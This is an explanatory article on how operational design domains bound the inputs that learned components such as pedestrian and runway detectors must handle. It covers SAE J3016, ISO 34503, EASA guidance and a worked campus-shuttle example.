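# Operational Design Domains as a Bound on the Inputs a Learned Component Must Handle

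## Why safety engineers need to know a component's inputs

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which a system, or one component of it, is designed to function. An automated car's ODD might be driving on dry motorways, in daylight, below a certain speed. The term comes from automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since extended it to any component that contains machine learning (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*).

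Operational design domains have drawn attention because of learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming it. A typical example is a detector that finds pedestrians or runways in camera images. Established methods for assuring software depend on engineers knowing in advance which inputs a component can receive, but nobody can list the images a camera will deliver. Engineers try to recover some of that knowledge by restricting where and when the system operates.

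### The classical premise

Suppose a routine sets the speed of a cooling fan from a temperature in whole degrees Celsius. Its specification allows readings from −40 to 125, and any reading outside that range produces an error code. The fan stays off below 60, runs at half speed from 60 to 89, and runs at full speed from 90 upwards. A tester can plan all the tests from these numbers.

The tester starts by dividing the possible readings into groups that the routine should treat alike. The fan routine has five: too cold to be valid, fan off, half speed, full speed, and too hot to be valid. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, calls each group an "equivalence class". *Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020), a US Navy report, examines the DO-178C definition, under which testing one representative value is as good as testing any other value in the class. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1*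 (2024), a standard text for certifying software testers, measures coverage as the share of identified classes, including invalid ones, that at least one test exercises. Readings of −60, 20, 75, 100 and 150 therefore give the fan routine 100% coverage.

Programmers most often make mistakes at the edges of a class, so testers add boundary values. The simpler version tests the values on either side of each edge: −41 and −40, 59 and 60, 89 and 90, 125 and 126. A stricter version adds the next value out on both sides, which doubles the count from eight tests to sixteen. The extra tests can catch mistakes that the simpler version misses. In ISTQB's example, a programmer writes "x = 10" where the specification requires "x ≤ 10". Inputs of 10 and 11 both give the right result, but 9 exposes the error. Boundary testing needs classes whose members have an order, since otherwise a value has no neighbours.

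The last piece is a run-time range check. NASA's *SWE-134*, a design requirement for safety-critical software, includes integrity checks on inputs, and its guidance is to validate input ranges at run time and reject values outside the specification. In the fan routine, this takes one comparison with −40 and one with 125.

When engineers know a component's inputs, they can write a short, finite test plan. A tester could try all 166 valid readings of one sensor, but four such sensors allow about 759 million combinations. Grouping each sensor's readings into five classes leaves only 625 combinations of classes. The program can also determine whether any reading is acceptable without human judgement. Finally, engineers have a reason to extend results from the inputs they tested to those they did not. Cantone bases this reason on the code. Two inputs are equivalent if they make the program follow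 the same path, so every possible input belongs to exactly one class.

That reason is not a proof, because two values can take the same path and only one of them cause a crash, as when a division fails because the denominator is zero. The evidence from practice is also mixed. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) describes early results that cast doubt on whether partitions and boundary tests were more useful than random inputs, and later results in which boundary tests could find more faults than either random testing or partitioning alone. Equivalence was always a working assumption, but engineers could examine it by reading the specification and the code.

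### What a neural network takes away

A neural network that reports whether a camera image contains a pedestrian has far more possible inputs than the fan routine. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 whole numbers, each between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

The number of possible inputs is a smaller problem for engineers than the lack of clear input classes, since many ordinary programs also have more inputs than anyone could try. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) contrasts images with the input to a routine that takes an integer, where the tester picks the minimum, the maximum, their neighbours and a value in between. For images the partitions are unclear, so the tester does not know where the boundaries are. For example, there is no obvious next image to test after the last one in which a pedestrian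 is still recognisable.

A neural network's code does not help engineers divide its inputs into classes. *DeepXplore* (2017), an early work on testing neural networks, points out that they have no explicit branches. In a plain feed-forward network, every image goes through the same sequence of arithmetic, so the same-path criterion, applied literally, would put all images into a single class and wrongly imply that one test is sufficient.

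Testers can fall back on grouping images by human descriptions, such as weather or road shape. In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) consider the class of images with sunny weather and a straight road, in which experts expect the network to detect a vehicle ahead. In their example, the network misses a white vehicle on a sunny, straight road covered with snow. They call the images' equivalence "believed" because it holds for the test cases collected so far, but one new case can break it. Engineers must then either correct the network or split the class, for instance by adding a category for snow. Splitting the class can leave gaps in a test set that had looked complete.

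The number of classes is a further problem. Cheng and Yan estimate that a driving function can easily need 50 categories. If each has only two values, testing every combination takes 2^50 cases, more than a quadrillion. Covering every pair of values takes at most 4,900 cases, but can miss a failure that occurs only when snow, low sun and a white vehicle are all present.

The range check also misses invalid images. Any pixel value from 0 to 255 is legal, so a picture of television static passes. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) compares conventional components with neural networks. A conventional component first tests whether the input is valid, then either runs its main logic or returns an error. A neural network performs largely the same computation on valid and invalid inputs and usually has no error value among its outputs,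 so the pedestrian detector still returns an answer about pedestrians when given static.

Dola and colleagues also examined three tools that generate test images for neural networks. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. Because no rule defined validity, the researchers had to estimate it by training another network to calculate how probable each image was under the training data, then choosing a cut-off. Invalid images also distorted coverage, measured as the share of neurons the tests activated. In one small network, 100 valid images activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the share to 81%. A tester trying to increase coverage would therefore have had an incentive to include invalid images.

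The underlying problem is a missing specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely, and Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A training set is a poor substitute because it contains finitely many examples, with no guarantee that they represent the infinitely many cases a specification can cover.

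They then scored the standard's verification and testing methods, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, about half of the methods in each group become unusable, even if engineers can interpret the implementation. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. For testing, then, the opacity of neural networks matters much less than the lack of a specification.

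### The proposed repair and its five conditions

Restricting the ODD reduces the range of inputs the network must handle without changing the network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats a trained model as a function from an input space to an output space, and the ODD as the description of that input space in the model's requirements. The model is correct if it matches the true function on every input in the space.

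Engineers mostly turn to learned components because they cannot fully specify the domain, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Starting with an ODD is still not entirely circular, because engineers can specify "clear daylight, one runway, within three nautical miles" without being able to write down what a runway looks like in pixels. The ODD describes the circumstances of the task, while engineers rely on the training data to define the task itself.

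For the repair to work, five conditions have to hold:

1. Engineers can write down the operating conditions.
2. Those conditions translate into limits on the component's inputs.
3. The data cover the conditions.
4. Tests inside the domain support a claim about the whole domain.
5. The system stays inside the domain while it operates.

The fan routine meets the first two together, because its operating condition, temperature, is also its input. For a network that uses a camera, the operating conditions and the inputs are different. Rainfall rate may be an attribute of the ODD (one of its named dimensions), but the network receives pixels, and a smear on the lens can change those pixels without changing any attribute of the weather or the road. Even describing the ODD is hard. Christensen and colleagues report that the ranges of some single parameters are evident, but that the connections between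 parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on something like weather. The resulting descriptions are often incomplete, and thorough data collection can't make up for that, because the data will cover the wrong domain.

Coverage and testing have to do the work of the equivalence class. In place of "these inputs take the same path", engineers argue from statistics that the inputs they tested resemble those to come. Pai defines a model's probability of failure as

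Pr(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x)

where the sum runs over every input x in the domain, p(x) is the probability that x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the model's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Such a figure describes the domain as a whole and promises nothing about any one image. A model that no longer learns will give the same wrong response to the same image every time. The figure also depends on how often each input turns up. A detector that fails on all images with snow, and on no others, has a failure probability of 1% where snow appears in one image in a hundred and 20% where it appears in one in five, although nothing in the detector has changed.

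*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) stresses that safety claims hold only while a system stays within its defined operational design domain. Developers often make the closed-world assumption, which is that training, test and operational data all come from the same distribution. A car that drives into fog thicker than its designers planned for breaks that assumption, even though no component has failed.

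### Four sets that are easy to confuse

An input can be "outside the domain" in several senses, and the remedies differ. The widest set contains every input the system could encounter. The ODD is the part of that set that the engineers choose and document. The training distribution is the population from which the training data came; inputs drawn from it are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular trained model gives an acceptably correct output. Retraining on the same data can change the model scope without changing the other sets.

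Hodge and colleagues illustrate the differences with a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD because the car was not designed to handle it. A rare domestic sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it because so few training images contain it. The model has failed to learn a third sign, even though it is in the training data, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings made the model worse at recognizing this sign. To deal with the Chinese sign, the developers have to keep the car inside its ODD or detect when it has left. More images should help with the rare sign. For the third sign, the developers have to change the model or how they train it.

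Hodge and colleagues count the unlearned sign in that last case as OOD with respect to the model, while Dario and colleagues would class it as an in-distribution error. The second usage is more helpful to an engineer because a check that only compares new inputs with the training data gives no reason to reject a sign that the data contain.

Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution and the model scope as overlapping regions within the ODD, where neither region contains the other. They acknowledge that placing both inside the ODD is a choice. In principle, the ODD and the training distribution need not be related, and a model may respond correctly to inputs outside both.

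For a system that finds runways during landing, the researchers checked 12,212 synthetic training images against the ODD and found only 7,868 of them, about 64%, inside it. The check was lenient because it covered the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, which the dataset did not record. The training set fitted inside the ODD only because they removed the other images before training.

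The model scope is harder to determine. To find its boundary, engineers would need to compare the model's answer with the correct answer for every possible image. In practice, they can do this only for the images they have tested.

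## How to write down an operational design domain

The first of the five conditions requires engineers to write down the operating conditions. For road vehicles, they can use two standards. SAE J3016 defines the term "operational design domain" (ODD), and ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary and format for stating those conditions. Both standards concern the ODD of a whole driving system, not of a single learned component.

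### The definition in SAE J3016

SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, defines the ODD in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as SAE J3016. An ODD can apply to a driving automation system or to one of its features. The definition lists limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or roadway, but the words "including, but not limited to" leave the list open. One of the examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

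A feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables define it, and works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. The vehicle on the military base leaves its ODD at sunset, even if it keeps to 20 mph and never approaches the gate.

J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is engaged. A Level 3 system relies on a person to take over when it fails or is about to leave its ODD. A Level 4 system must handle these situations itself, if necessary by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop on the hard shoulder. A Level 5 system differs from a Level 4 system only in having no ODD to stay within. A driverless taxi that works only in one city centre is therefore Level 4, no matter how well it drives. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago, because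 barriers keep out most of what makes driving hard.

A Level 5 system still has limits. SAE International expects it to drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary vehicle. In a white-out or on a flooded road, it may pull over and wait. Its limits are therefore set by what a human driver can handle. Nobody has written that down as a list of conditions, so a developer who aims for Level 5 gives up the bound on inputs that an ODD could provide.

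An ODD records what a developer intends, which may differ from what the vehicle can do. SAE International assigns automation levels by design intent because no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, and it notes that business considerations such as revenue can also shape an ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) instead describes the ODD as the conditions in which the vehicle is capable of operating, which is a stronger claim that a developer needs evidence to make.

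The current edition of J3016 dates from April 2021. SAE International wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes an equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. ISO now lists its text as due for revision, and work on a successor, also a joint ISO/SAE document, began in August 2023. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, told SAE International in an interview that J3016 is a convention and "could be other than it is".

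### The vocabulary in ISO 34503

J3016 deliberately gives little detail about the attributes of an ODD. ISO (2023) fills that gap in ISO 34503, which applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4 and sorts operating conditions into three classes:

- **Scenery elements** are the parts of the surroundings that stay in place. They include zones, junctions, the drivable area, and fixed and temporary structures. Under the drivable area, the standard treats type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface separately.
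- **Environmental conditions** cover weather (air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall), particulates in the air, illumination and connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the traffic agents, meaning anyone who uses the road or pavement, and the subject vehicle, which is the automated vehicle itself.

Some of the classifications are unexpected. A movable bridge counts as scenery because it stays in place even though parts of it move. A lost data connection is an environmental condition, like rain. A dirty camera lens doesn't clearly fit any of the three classes. An informative annex on "operational design conditions" extends the ODD to aspects inside the vehicle but imposes no requirements.

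These classes form a common taxonomy, which developers use as a checklist when selecting what to include in the ODD for a particular system. The author decides how much detail to give. In ISO's example, a city council writes an ODD into a procurement specification, while a manufacturer writes one to explain a vehicle's capabilities and support its safety case. An author who uses a broad attribute must also account for the standard sub-attributes beneath it, so listing "junctions" means dealing with roundabouts too.

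Others had attempted such a list before ISO. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020) published a lexicon of variables and definitions so that manufacturers, public authorities and the public would use the same words. The lexicon is intended for Level 4 vehicles that a company manages as a fleet, not privately owned cars. In the same year, Britain's standards body, BSI, issued its own taxonomy, which informed the ISO standard. BSI has since revised that document as *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), which gives guidance on applying ISO 34503, with additional examples and more on the grammar of ODD statements.

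### An ODD for a campus shuttle

ISO 34503 provides for three kinds of statement. Inclusions specify what is inside the ODD, exclusions specify what is outside it, and conditionals make one attribute depend on another. The table applies them to an imaginary Level 4 shuttle on a university campus, with invented numbers. Anything the table does not list counts as outside the ODD.

| Class | Included | Excluded | Conditional |
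|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | The mapped campus loop; two-lane asphalt roads, dry or wet; junctions | Roundabouts | |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall up to 4 mm/h; illumination of at least 1,000 lux; air temperature from 3 to 35 °C | Snowfall; visibility below 200 m | If rainfall exceeds 2 mm/h, shuttle speed is at most 12 km/h |
| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars and vans; shuttle speed up to 20 km/h | Horse riders | |

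An engineer applies the table by comparing it with the current operational domain (COD), ISO's term for the conditions immediately around the vehicle at a given moment. Suppose rain is falling at 3 mm/h, the light is 6,000 lux, the air is 15 °C, and the shuttle is moving at 18 km/h. Each value is within its own range, but the combination violates the conditional. The shuttle can return to its ODD by slowing to 12 km/h. If the rain increases to 5 mm/h, no change of speed will return the shuttle to its ODD, and it needs a fallback.

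Conditionals are the hardest part of an ODD to complete. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and the shuttle's ODD has a rule for only one of them. Christensen and colleagues warn that engineers can hardly define such connections beforehand. The shuttle's developer, for example, may know that rain lengthens braking distances but not how low sun on a wet road affects the pedestrian detector.

ISO also asks for objective boundaries. People can disagree about whether rain is "light", but they can use a gauge to check whether it exceeds 4 mm/h. The ODD also has to state the period over which the rate is averaged. If a shower drops 1 mm of rain in five minutes and then stops, the average is 12 mm/h over those five minutes, which puts the shuttle outside its ODD, but only 1 mm/h over the whole hour, which keeps it inside.

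### Leaves, cones and a police officer

In late October, wet leaves cover 50 metres of the loop. The rain has stopped and the light is good. Engineers might disagree about whether the surface is wet asphalt, which is inside the ODD, or a surface that the ODD does not list. The answer matters because friction affects stopping distance. From 20 km/h, once the brakes take hold, the shuttle needs about 2.2 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.7 and about 7.9 metres if it is 0.2. The developer could replace "dry or wet" with a minimum friction coefficient, but then someone has to measure the friction before the shuttle reaches the leaves. That limit would also not address leaves that hide the lane markings from the camera.

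Short stretches like this are harder to judge under J3016. A brief change in conditions does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD, because the automated system determines when a change calls for fallback. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 motorway feature requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short distance, the feature keeps operating by using other cues, such as a digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they fade again for longer, it asks the human to take over.

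This may be sensible driving, but it lets the system set its own boundary, which is hard to reconcile with ISO's call for an objective one. A developer could meet both aims by writing the tolerance into the ODD, for example by requiring visible lane lines with gaps of no more than two seconds.

Next, workers dig up half the road and mark a temporary lane with cones. The taxonomy helps here because it has a heading for temporary structures, so a developer who works through it will consider them before any roadworks begin. The shuttle's ODD includes no such structures, so the temporary lane is outside it.

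Developers can reasonably differ on whether to include roadworks in an ODD. One example ODD in J3016 excludes roads under construction. In another example, a Level 4 vehicle encounters unannounced roadworks inside its ODD, cannot find a way around them, and contacts a remote assistant, who sends it a new path. A vehicle may therefore need help to get past roadworks even when its ODD includes them.

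Finally, a police officer stands at a junction and waves the shuttle through a stop sign. The ODD includes pedestrians, so it covers an officer on foot. The officer's gesture is the hard part, and ISO assigns the behaviour of traffic participants to test scenarios, not to the ODD. Similarly, under J3016, an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is only creating a condition for the system to sense, not driving the vehicle remotely.

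On this reading, the shuttle is inside its ODD and must respond correctly to the gesture. If the developer cannot achieve that, the ODD must explicitly exclude people directing traffic, and the shuttle must be able to recognise them. In SAE International's example of emergency workers rerouting traffic, a Level 3 vehicle hands over to a human, but a Level 4 shuttle cannot depend on a human to take over.

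### What happens to unlisted conditions

Whether the leaves and the temporary lane are inside the ODD depends partly on the rule that anything unlisted is outside. ASAM, a standards association for the automotive industry, calls this the restrictive mode in its work on OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the alternative, a permissive mode in which anything unlisted is inside. The author of an ODD can choose a mode for the whole definition or for individual attributes.

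If the shuttle's developer keeps the restrictive mode for quantities such as rainfall and speed but makes everything else permissive, the leaves and the temporary lane are now inside the ODD, however the leaves are classified. The officer was already inside it. The shuttle may now enter conditions its developer never considered, although its brakes and detector have not changed.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) describes a permissive definition as one that includes everything except what its author explicitly excludes. The paper supports only restrictive definitions for now. A permissive definition would be worse for rainfall than a restrictive one, because listing "up to 4 mm/h" as included would not rule out a downpour of 40 mm/h. The developer would have to exclude anything above 4 mm/h instead.

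Only the restrictive mode can bound what a learned component must handle, because a permissive ODD includes every condition its author forgot to exclude. But nobody can apply the restrictive rule literally. Every scene has features that no ODD lists, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and a shuttle that stopped for all of them could never operate. In practice, the rule excludes unlisted values of named attributes, such as a new type of junction, but allows any value of an attribute that nobody has named. The rule also has no effect on conditions that the shuttle cannot detect. A shuttle that cannot recognise leaves will drive over them in either mode.

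A machine-readable ODD at least lets a computer apply the chosen rule consistently. ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 and still lists it as the current version. Engineers can express the standard's common data model in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in spreadsheets or in ASAM's own language for driving scenarios, and can translate an ODD between these formats. The standard covers the COD as well as the ODD, so software can compare the two. An earlier ASAM concept paper required the format to be measurable, verifiable, extensible and readable by both people and machines. A developer must still decide which attributes to include, because a computer can process an ODD without errors even if it lacks an entry for leaves.

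### The place where the system will run

ISO also uses the term target operational domain (TOD) for the conditions in which developers expect to deploy a system. The ODD is specific to the shuttle, but several competing shuttles could face the same TOD because it describes the campus. If the TOD fits inside the ODD, the shuttle should never leave its ODD while it stays on the campus. Any part of the TOD outside the ODD is a known set of conditions that would take the shuttle out of its ODD.

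The standard is less clear about which of the two is normally larger. ISO writes that the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD, but two paragraphs later it says that the ODD of any system operating in a TOD can generally be expected to be a superset of the TOD. It then adds that either can contain the other, depending on the design.

The draft that ISO put to a vote in 2022 described the TOD as the conditions a system may experience, and contained only the first of these statements. The published version adds that the system "is required to safely operate in" those conditions and that the ODD is expected to be larger.

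Both statements make sense if "TOD" has two meanings. It can be a description of everything that happens in a place, which no ODD will fully cover, or a requirement that sets the minimum an ODD must cover. If rain on the campus sometimes reaches 10 mm/h and the shuttle's limit is 4 mm/h, a university that treats the TOD as a requirement should reject the shuttle, but one that treats it as a description can accept the shuttle, provided the shuttle stops safely when rain exceeds that limit. ISO supports the second approach by asking for risk mitigation wherever the TOD exceeds the ODD.

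For most real sites, neither the ODD nor the TOD contains the other. The shuttle's ODD allows 35 °C, which a cool campus may never reach, and excludes heavy rain, which the campus does get. The conditions in the TOD but outside the ODD are the ones that matter for safety, and engineers can list them only in terms of attributes they have already named.

### The objection that the list is incomplete

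ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the TOD. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to use an ODD to recover a known set of inputs. A missing value is fairly easy to deal with, since a developer who has listed rainfall can ask what happens above 4 mm/h. But if the ODD omits a whole attribute, nothing in it prompts the developer to consider that attribute.

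The history of the taxonomies gives reason to expect such gaps. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* reports that Mendiboure and colleagues compared several ODD taxonomies and built a joint one. It also reports that Rødseth and colleagues adapted the idea to autonomous ships, developing a separate taxonomy and adding the capabilities of human operators and of fallbacks, which the ODD definition for automated driving leaves out. Smaller additions also came late. ISO's 2022 draft listed motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians among its examples of vulnerable road users, and the published standard added horse riders.

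Taxonomies differ mostly because they serve different purposes, and a ship's taxonomy needs attributes that a shuttle's can omit. But the shuttle's developer still has no way of showing that the campus needs only the attributes on the list. Cheng and Yan's missing category for snow, for example, was discovered only when the network failed.

An incomplete list can still be testable. ISO requires an ODD to be testable, and engineers can use the ODD's definition to decide whether a test scenario is inside it, outside it or at its boundary. ISO also requires them to compare their scenarios with the ODD to see how well the tests cover it, and stresses the importance of testing outside it. If the shuttle's developer has never tested rain between 3 and 4 mm/h, this comparison will reveal the gap. If the shuttle skids on leaves, the developer can add a surface attribute, write new scenarios and check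 whether older results still apply. If the developer had promised only that the shuttle would operate "in normal conditions", nobody could tell which tests were missing or what had to change after the skid.

This reply is a good reason to write the list down, but the list can still be incomplete. Engineers calculate coverage from the attributes they have named, so if they haven't named leaves, a test set can reach 100% without containing any. They have to find missing attributes from other sources, such as incidents, local knowledge of the site, or test drives that go wrong for reasons not on the list. The fan routine in the classical example didn't have this problem because every possible reading was a number on one known scale.

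Because no ODD will be exhaustive, ISO calls for mechanisms that carry out a fallback manoeuvre when the system leaves its ODD. Such a mechanism can act only if the system detects the exit, but ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring of ODD attributes or basic test procedures for them. Under J3016, Level 3 and Level 4 features are expected to monitor and enforce their ODD limits, but J3016 is a taxonomy and sets no requirements for how they do so. A developer can therefore follow ISO 34503 in setting a rainfall limit of 4 mm/h for a shuttle that cannot measure rain.

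## How to turn operating conditions into limits on sensor input

The campus shuttle's ODD allows rain of up to 4 mm/h, but its pedestrian detector receives images rather than a rainfall rate. Engineers have to work out which images the permitted conditions can produce before the ODD can bound what the detector must handle. Much of the detailed work on this step comes from aviation, where the European regulator asks for a separate ODD for the learned component.

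### One domain for the system, another for the component

J3016 and ISO 34503 describe the operating conditions of a whole driving system. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system. It uses "operational design domain" (ODD) only for the conditions of the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the learned model. A car maker's ODD is therefore an operational domain in EASA's vocabulary. The terms "system-level ODD" and "component-level ODD" avoid this ambiguity.

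EASA made the split because engineers usually describe a system's conditions in too little detail to select training data. Much like the shuttle's ODD, a component-level ODD lists parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them. It also gives the distribution of values within each range, because a learned component's probability of failure depends on how often each input occurs.

Developers have to trace each component-level parameter to its system-level counterpart, if it has one. Some don't because they describe the sensor, such as a camera's brightness and contrast, the blur that vibration causes, or a microphone's sensitivity. A smeared lens doesn't clearly fit any of ISO 34503's classes, but a component-level ODD could at least account for it with a limit on blur.

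The component's range for a parameter may be narrower than the system's. If an aircraft has to land in light rain and the network works only in dry weather, something other than the network must guide the landing when it rains. EASA also allows the component's range to be wider than the system's in exceptional cases, to improve the model's performance for that parameter.

EASA tests its guidance on a landing aid from Daedalean, in which a network finds the runway in camera images. The system-level parameters include altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. At component level, EASA adds brightness and contrast. The network's input is a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, and limits on brightness and contrast restrict only two summary figures calculated from those numbers. Television static with suitable brightness and contrast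 would satisfy both limits. EASA accepts that computer vision needs some parameters that engineers define by their meaning, and it relies on experts to check whether the list is correct and complete.

The guidance therefore specifies what developers must produce but largely leaves the method to them. Stefani (2026) observes that EASA requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the component's ODD, but that there is no standard engineering method for turning an abstract ODD into verifiable evidence.

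EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for aviation, is drafting a standard for the development process, ED-324/ARP6983, with SAE International. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International (2025) expected publication in June 2026. As of early December 2026, the standard is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the working group responsible, now gives 31 December 2026 as the target, with a supporting report to follow in June 2027.

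EASA's own rules are unfinished too. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual fields of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The concept paper is guidance that prepares for such rules, and EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of it for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

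### Kinds of data inside and outside a domain

The draft standard builds on *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), which gives an account of ODDs that starts from data. In this account, engineers pass operating conditions down in stages, from the aircraft to a subsystem, then to the learned component, and finally to the model. The component includes both the model and the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. Each stage has its own ODD, which may be smaller than the one above it.

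One example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound). A component that works only during take-off has to handle Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. A take-off at −500 feet is inside the component's operational design domain (ODD) but outside the model's, so the surrounding software has to intercept that input and send it to another function.

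Kaakai and colleagues call data "nominal" if they are correct and lie in the interior of the domain. The table lists the other categories, with examples for the model's ODD.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, in a combination the model must handle | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
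| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, in a combination outside the intended function | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | At least one parameter is outside its range | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | An error has put a wrong value inside the domain | The same outlier after a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 |
| Novelty | The data are inside the domain only because the ODD lacks a parameter | A permitted speed and altitude in much warmer air than the training data covered |

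Kaakai's edge and corner cases resemble the boundary values that a tester would choose for the fan routine. EASA, however, uses "edge case" for a rare value, even one in the middle of its range, so a test set full of EASA's edge cases might contain none of Kaakai's.

A range check catches outliers but not inliers or novelties. Engineers may be able to expose an inlier by comparing the reading with one from an independent sensor. A novelty is harder to detect. For example, the same airspeed is Mach 0.300 in air at 0 °C and about Mach 0.285 at 30 °C. Both values are within range, but a model trained only in cold air may respond wrongly to the second. Kaakai and colleagues point out that run-time monitoring may miss novelties altogether. If engineers knew how to detect the relevant feature, they would have made it a parameter of the ODD. They can sometimes still detect the effect, for instance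 when the model's output is outside its permitted range.

The wet leaves on the shuttle's route are a novelty in this sense if the ODD counts them as wet asphalt. The category names the missing-attribute problem but doesn't help engineers find the attribute. They usually find it during testing, when they validate the ODD, or after the system enters service. Some outliers also turn out to belong inside the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft, for example, can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the developers have either excluded such aircraft deliberately or overlooked a requirement.

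In the flight-envelope example, anyone can plot a point and see which side of the boundary it falls on. The same categories are much harder to apply to a camera image, because someone first has to define the boundary.

### Where a landing aircraft may be

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to turn operating conditions into limits on sensor input for vision-based landing, the task that Dario and colleagues later used to test run-time monitors. A camera on the aircraft's nose looks towards the runway. A network draws a box around the runway in the image, and a later stage finds the runway's four corners within the box. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners. The paper derives an ODD for the network that draws the box.

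The researchers began with a "generic landing approach cone", which they based on aeronautical standards and defined with six parameters. Distances and path angles are measured relative to the aiming point, where the pilot intends to touch down. This point is 300 metres beyond the threshold at the start of the runway.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the aiming point, measured along the ground | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
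| Vertical path angle | Angle of the approach below the horizontal | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Sideways angle from the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Direction of the nose relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | Nose up or down | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | Bank to the left or right | −10° to 10° |

At 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres), an aircraft in the cone may be up to about 390 metres to either side of the centreline and between 213 and 369 metres high. At 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres), the cone narrows to 10 metres either side and heights of 6 to 10 metres. Given the aircraft's position and orientation, software needs only twelve comparisons to decide whether it is inside, so at this level the ODD is as easy to check as the fan routine's temperature range.

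### Restrictions from the detector and the image generator

Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the ODD. The runway must have a "piano", the pattern of stripes near the threshold. The aircraft may be in the approach cone of only one runway at a time, and that runway must be fully visible in the image.

The one-runway rule exists because an object detector can find runways but, without further help, can hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should use. Suppose two parallel runways lie 300 metres apart, with their aiming points side by side. An aircraft lined up with one of them is inside both runways' cones until it is about 2.3 nautical miles away, so it starts its approach outside the ODD and enters it on the way down. Cappi and colleagues accept that such restrictions have to go back to the designers of the whole system, who must either agree to them or change the design.

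The full-visibility rule removes every position closer than 300 metres, or 0.16 nautical miles, although the cone includes some of them. At 0.08 nautical miles, the aircraft has already passed the threshold, so a forward-facing camera cannot see the whole runway. An engineer who checked each parameter only against its own range would miss this conflict.

The image generator further restricted the ODD. Labelling enough real photographs would have cost too much, so the researchers made most of their images with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They therefore limited the ODD to clear daylight with no clouds or precipitation. They no longer needed that limit when they later added Microsoft Flight Simulator as an image source, although neither the aircraft nor the network had changed.

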